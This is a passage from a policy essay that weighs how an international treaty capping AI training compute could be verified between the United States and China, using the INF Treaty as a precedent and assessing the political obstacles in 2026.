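| Repeating parts of declared training runs | Medium | 1–5 years | Developers, who would have to share code and models |
| A data centre both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years | Both governments |
| A tamper-proof processor beside each chip | Medium | 2–5 years | Chip makers or owners, and both governments |
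| Blocking the operations that training uses | Low | 2–15 years | Chip makers and software developers |

Scher and Thiergart don't provide a second set of ratings for ordinary politics, but their definitions show how the ratings would change. Counting the chips in a Chinese data centre needs no new technology, so it rates high if China lets the inspectors in, but it would rate low if China refuses, because the visit would then be politically unacceptable. The ratings for the register, the interviews and the slow connections would fall in the same way. Only satellite images and other kinds of spying would clearly keep their ratings, and they work best on large sites.

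The estimated times would grow too. The estimate for a register of chips is less than a year with strong political will, but Congress had still not passed the much narrower Chip Security Act 19 months after its introduction.

Technology and political will can each partly make up for a lack of the other. Two countries that trusted each other enough to exchange inspectors could soon start verifying compliance using cameras and staff. Countries that refused inspectors would need chips that report securely on themselves, which are years away. Most of the mechanisms ready today therefore require the most intrusive access, which a government reluctant to sign would also be reluctant to allow.

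### The political case against a treaty

The most common objection is that the United States and China are rivals. The United States leads in AI and would have to give up that advantage, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. Each country would also suspect the other of hiding chips. Scher and colleagues reply that a treaty has to include both countries and, eventually, all others. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

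A country might also sign and then cheat, because it would keep the benefits of a secret model while the whole world shared the risk. Suppose a government would gain B from a secret run and lose L if others caught it, and the probability of being caught is p. The treaty deters it only if:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

If the gain is four times the loss, the probability of being caught has to be above 80%. If leaders think that superintelligence would bring lasting military dominance, the gain might be 99 times the loss, and the probability would have to be above 99%. The hidden-cluster figures make detection that reliable implausible for a cap of 10^24. Scher and colleagues would answer that no government gains from a superintelligence it can't control, but that argument deters only leaders who believe they would lose control.

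This belief is the main point of disagreement. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of extinction should be enough to make governments act, and that leaders would act if they understood the risk. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most of the researchers gave a lower number. Given this much disagreement among experts, a leader could reasonably want more evidence before accepting a decades-long halt.

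AI also has many peaceful uses, which makes a long ban hard to keep. Voters would notice a delayed medical treatment or a company that moved abroad, but nobody can point to a catastrophe that a treaty prevented. The draft's exemptions for medical and other specialised systems reduce these losses but don't eliminate them, because the treaty is meant to stop improvements in the general-purpose models that people use most.

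People who expect any ban to fail for these reasons would rather make societies more resilient and require some openness from whoever is in the lead. Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, take far fewer resources than defending against them. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have better tools for a time. This is a good argument against relying on resilience alone, but it doesn't make a treaty easier to enforce.

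Amodei rejects a pause partly because authoritarian states might overtake the countries that paused. That objection is strong against a pause by democracies alone, but weaker against a treaty that China has signed and inspectors can check. He seems to reject a halt despite thinking the danger is substantial, since Scher and colleagues quote him as putting the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10% to 25%. A cap of 10^24 FLOP would also severely restrict the main business of the company he runs.

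Others fear that the treaty would concentrate power. Governments would know where every large group of chips was, approve medium-sized training runs and monitor researchers, and the American and Chinese governments would initially control the executive council. Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could abuse these powers, but they argue that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. That argument is weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is 50 years away, because the treaty would impose surveillance now to prevent a remote danger.

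Because political will is lacking, Scher and colleagues propose building up to the full treaty in stages, beginning with openness and confidence-building between countries. The early stages require little of governments, so they could start now. But AI keeps improving in the meantime. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of the work of AI research, limits on training will no longer be enough, and inspectors will also have to control how people run existing models. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of improvement at Anthropic suggests that this point may be close.

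### Verification or will first: the INF Treaty

Scher and Thiergart say effective verification has helped bring about past agreements, and cite a study of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the treaty in December 1987 and destroyed all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each country let the other's inspectors visit missile bases and watch the gates of one missile factory around the clock.

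The order of events suggests that political will came first. Talks began in 1981 and collapsed in 1983, when the Soviet delegation walked out over new American missiles in Europe. Soviet governments had long rejected foreign inspectors as spies, but Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and wanted to reduce the cost of the arms race, accepted them. Much of the inspectors' work was counting and measuring missiles, which the two countries could have done years earlier if both had been willing.

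Earlier work on verification may still have helped. Once both leaders wanted a treaty, negotiators needed detailed inspection rules that their own militaries would accept, and the earlier work would have made those rules quicker to write. Inspections also gave a government that doubted the other side's honesty a reason to sign.

A cap on training compute would be harder to verify than the INF Treaty. That treaty banned a whole class of weapons, so a single missile found after the deadline proved a violation. Finding an H100 chip would not prove a violation of a compute cap, because its owner may be using it for permitted work. The missiles also had no civilian use, so destroying them harmed hardly anyone outside the military.

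The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of developing a banned missile. Inspections had already ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970 and has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining it, and North Korea left and then tested one. Most people would still call it a success because it probably kept the number of nuclear states low. Scher and colleagues hold their own treaty to a much stricter standard because they consider a single superintelligence, built anywhere, to be as dangerous as a full nuclear war.

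### Movement in 2026

Support for slowing AI development became more visible in 2026, though mostly in forms well short of a treaty. "Pacing the Frontier", a letter from AI company employees, is relevant because a treaty would need people inside the companies to report violations. But a request to slow down is much easier to sign than a ban that could last decades and would end many of the signatories' current work.

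Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligent AI is closer to the treaty's aims. It would bind only the United States, so by Scher and colleagues' estimate it might gain about six months. It could help a treaty by showing China that the United States is prepared to limit its own companies. But it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January, and Trump could veto any successor bill.

After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The next exchange was due by November. Scher and colleagues would begin with confidence-building measures of this sort, but an incident channel doesn't require either country to count its chips or limit a training run.

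### Which limit would decide

The United States and China would be very unlikely to adopt a cap soon, even if they had a perfect way to verify it. Trump opposes slowing down, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government is worried enough to agree to a halt. The deciding obstacle to signing a treaty is therefore political for now, whatever the cap.

Whether a signed treaty would work depends heavily on where it sets the compute limit. With two determined governments, a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP looks enforceable with methods that exist or are nearly ready, because a violator would need tens of thousands of hidden chips to finish such a run within a year. But that ban might not prevent the danger, since nobody knows whether a superintelligence would take that much compute. A ban at 10^24 FLOP leaves a larger margin of safety but faces a technical obstacle as well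 as a political one, because even two willing governments could not be confident of finding the 79 hidden chips a violator would need.

The political limit could also disappear much faster than the technical one. After a disaster, governments might agree to a halt within weeks, as the comparison with September 2001 implies. They could send inspectors to the large data centres they already know about, but a data centre that both sides trust could take up to six years to build, and tamper-proof processors could take up to five. If work on these hadn't started before the disaster, the cap governments could enforce would be closer to 10^27 than to 10^24.
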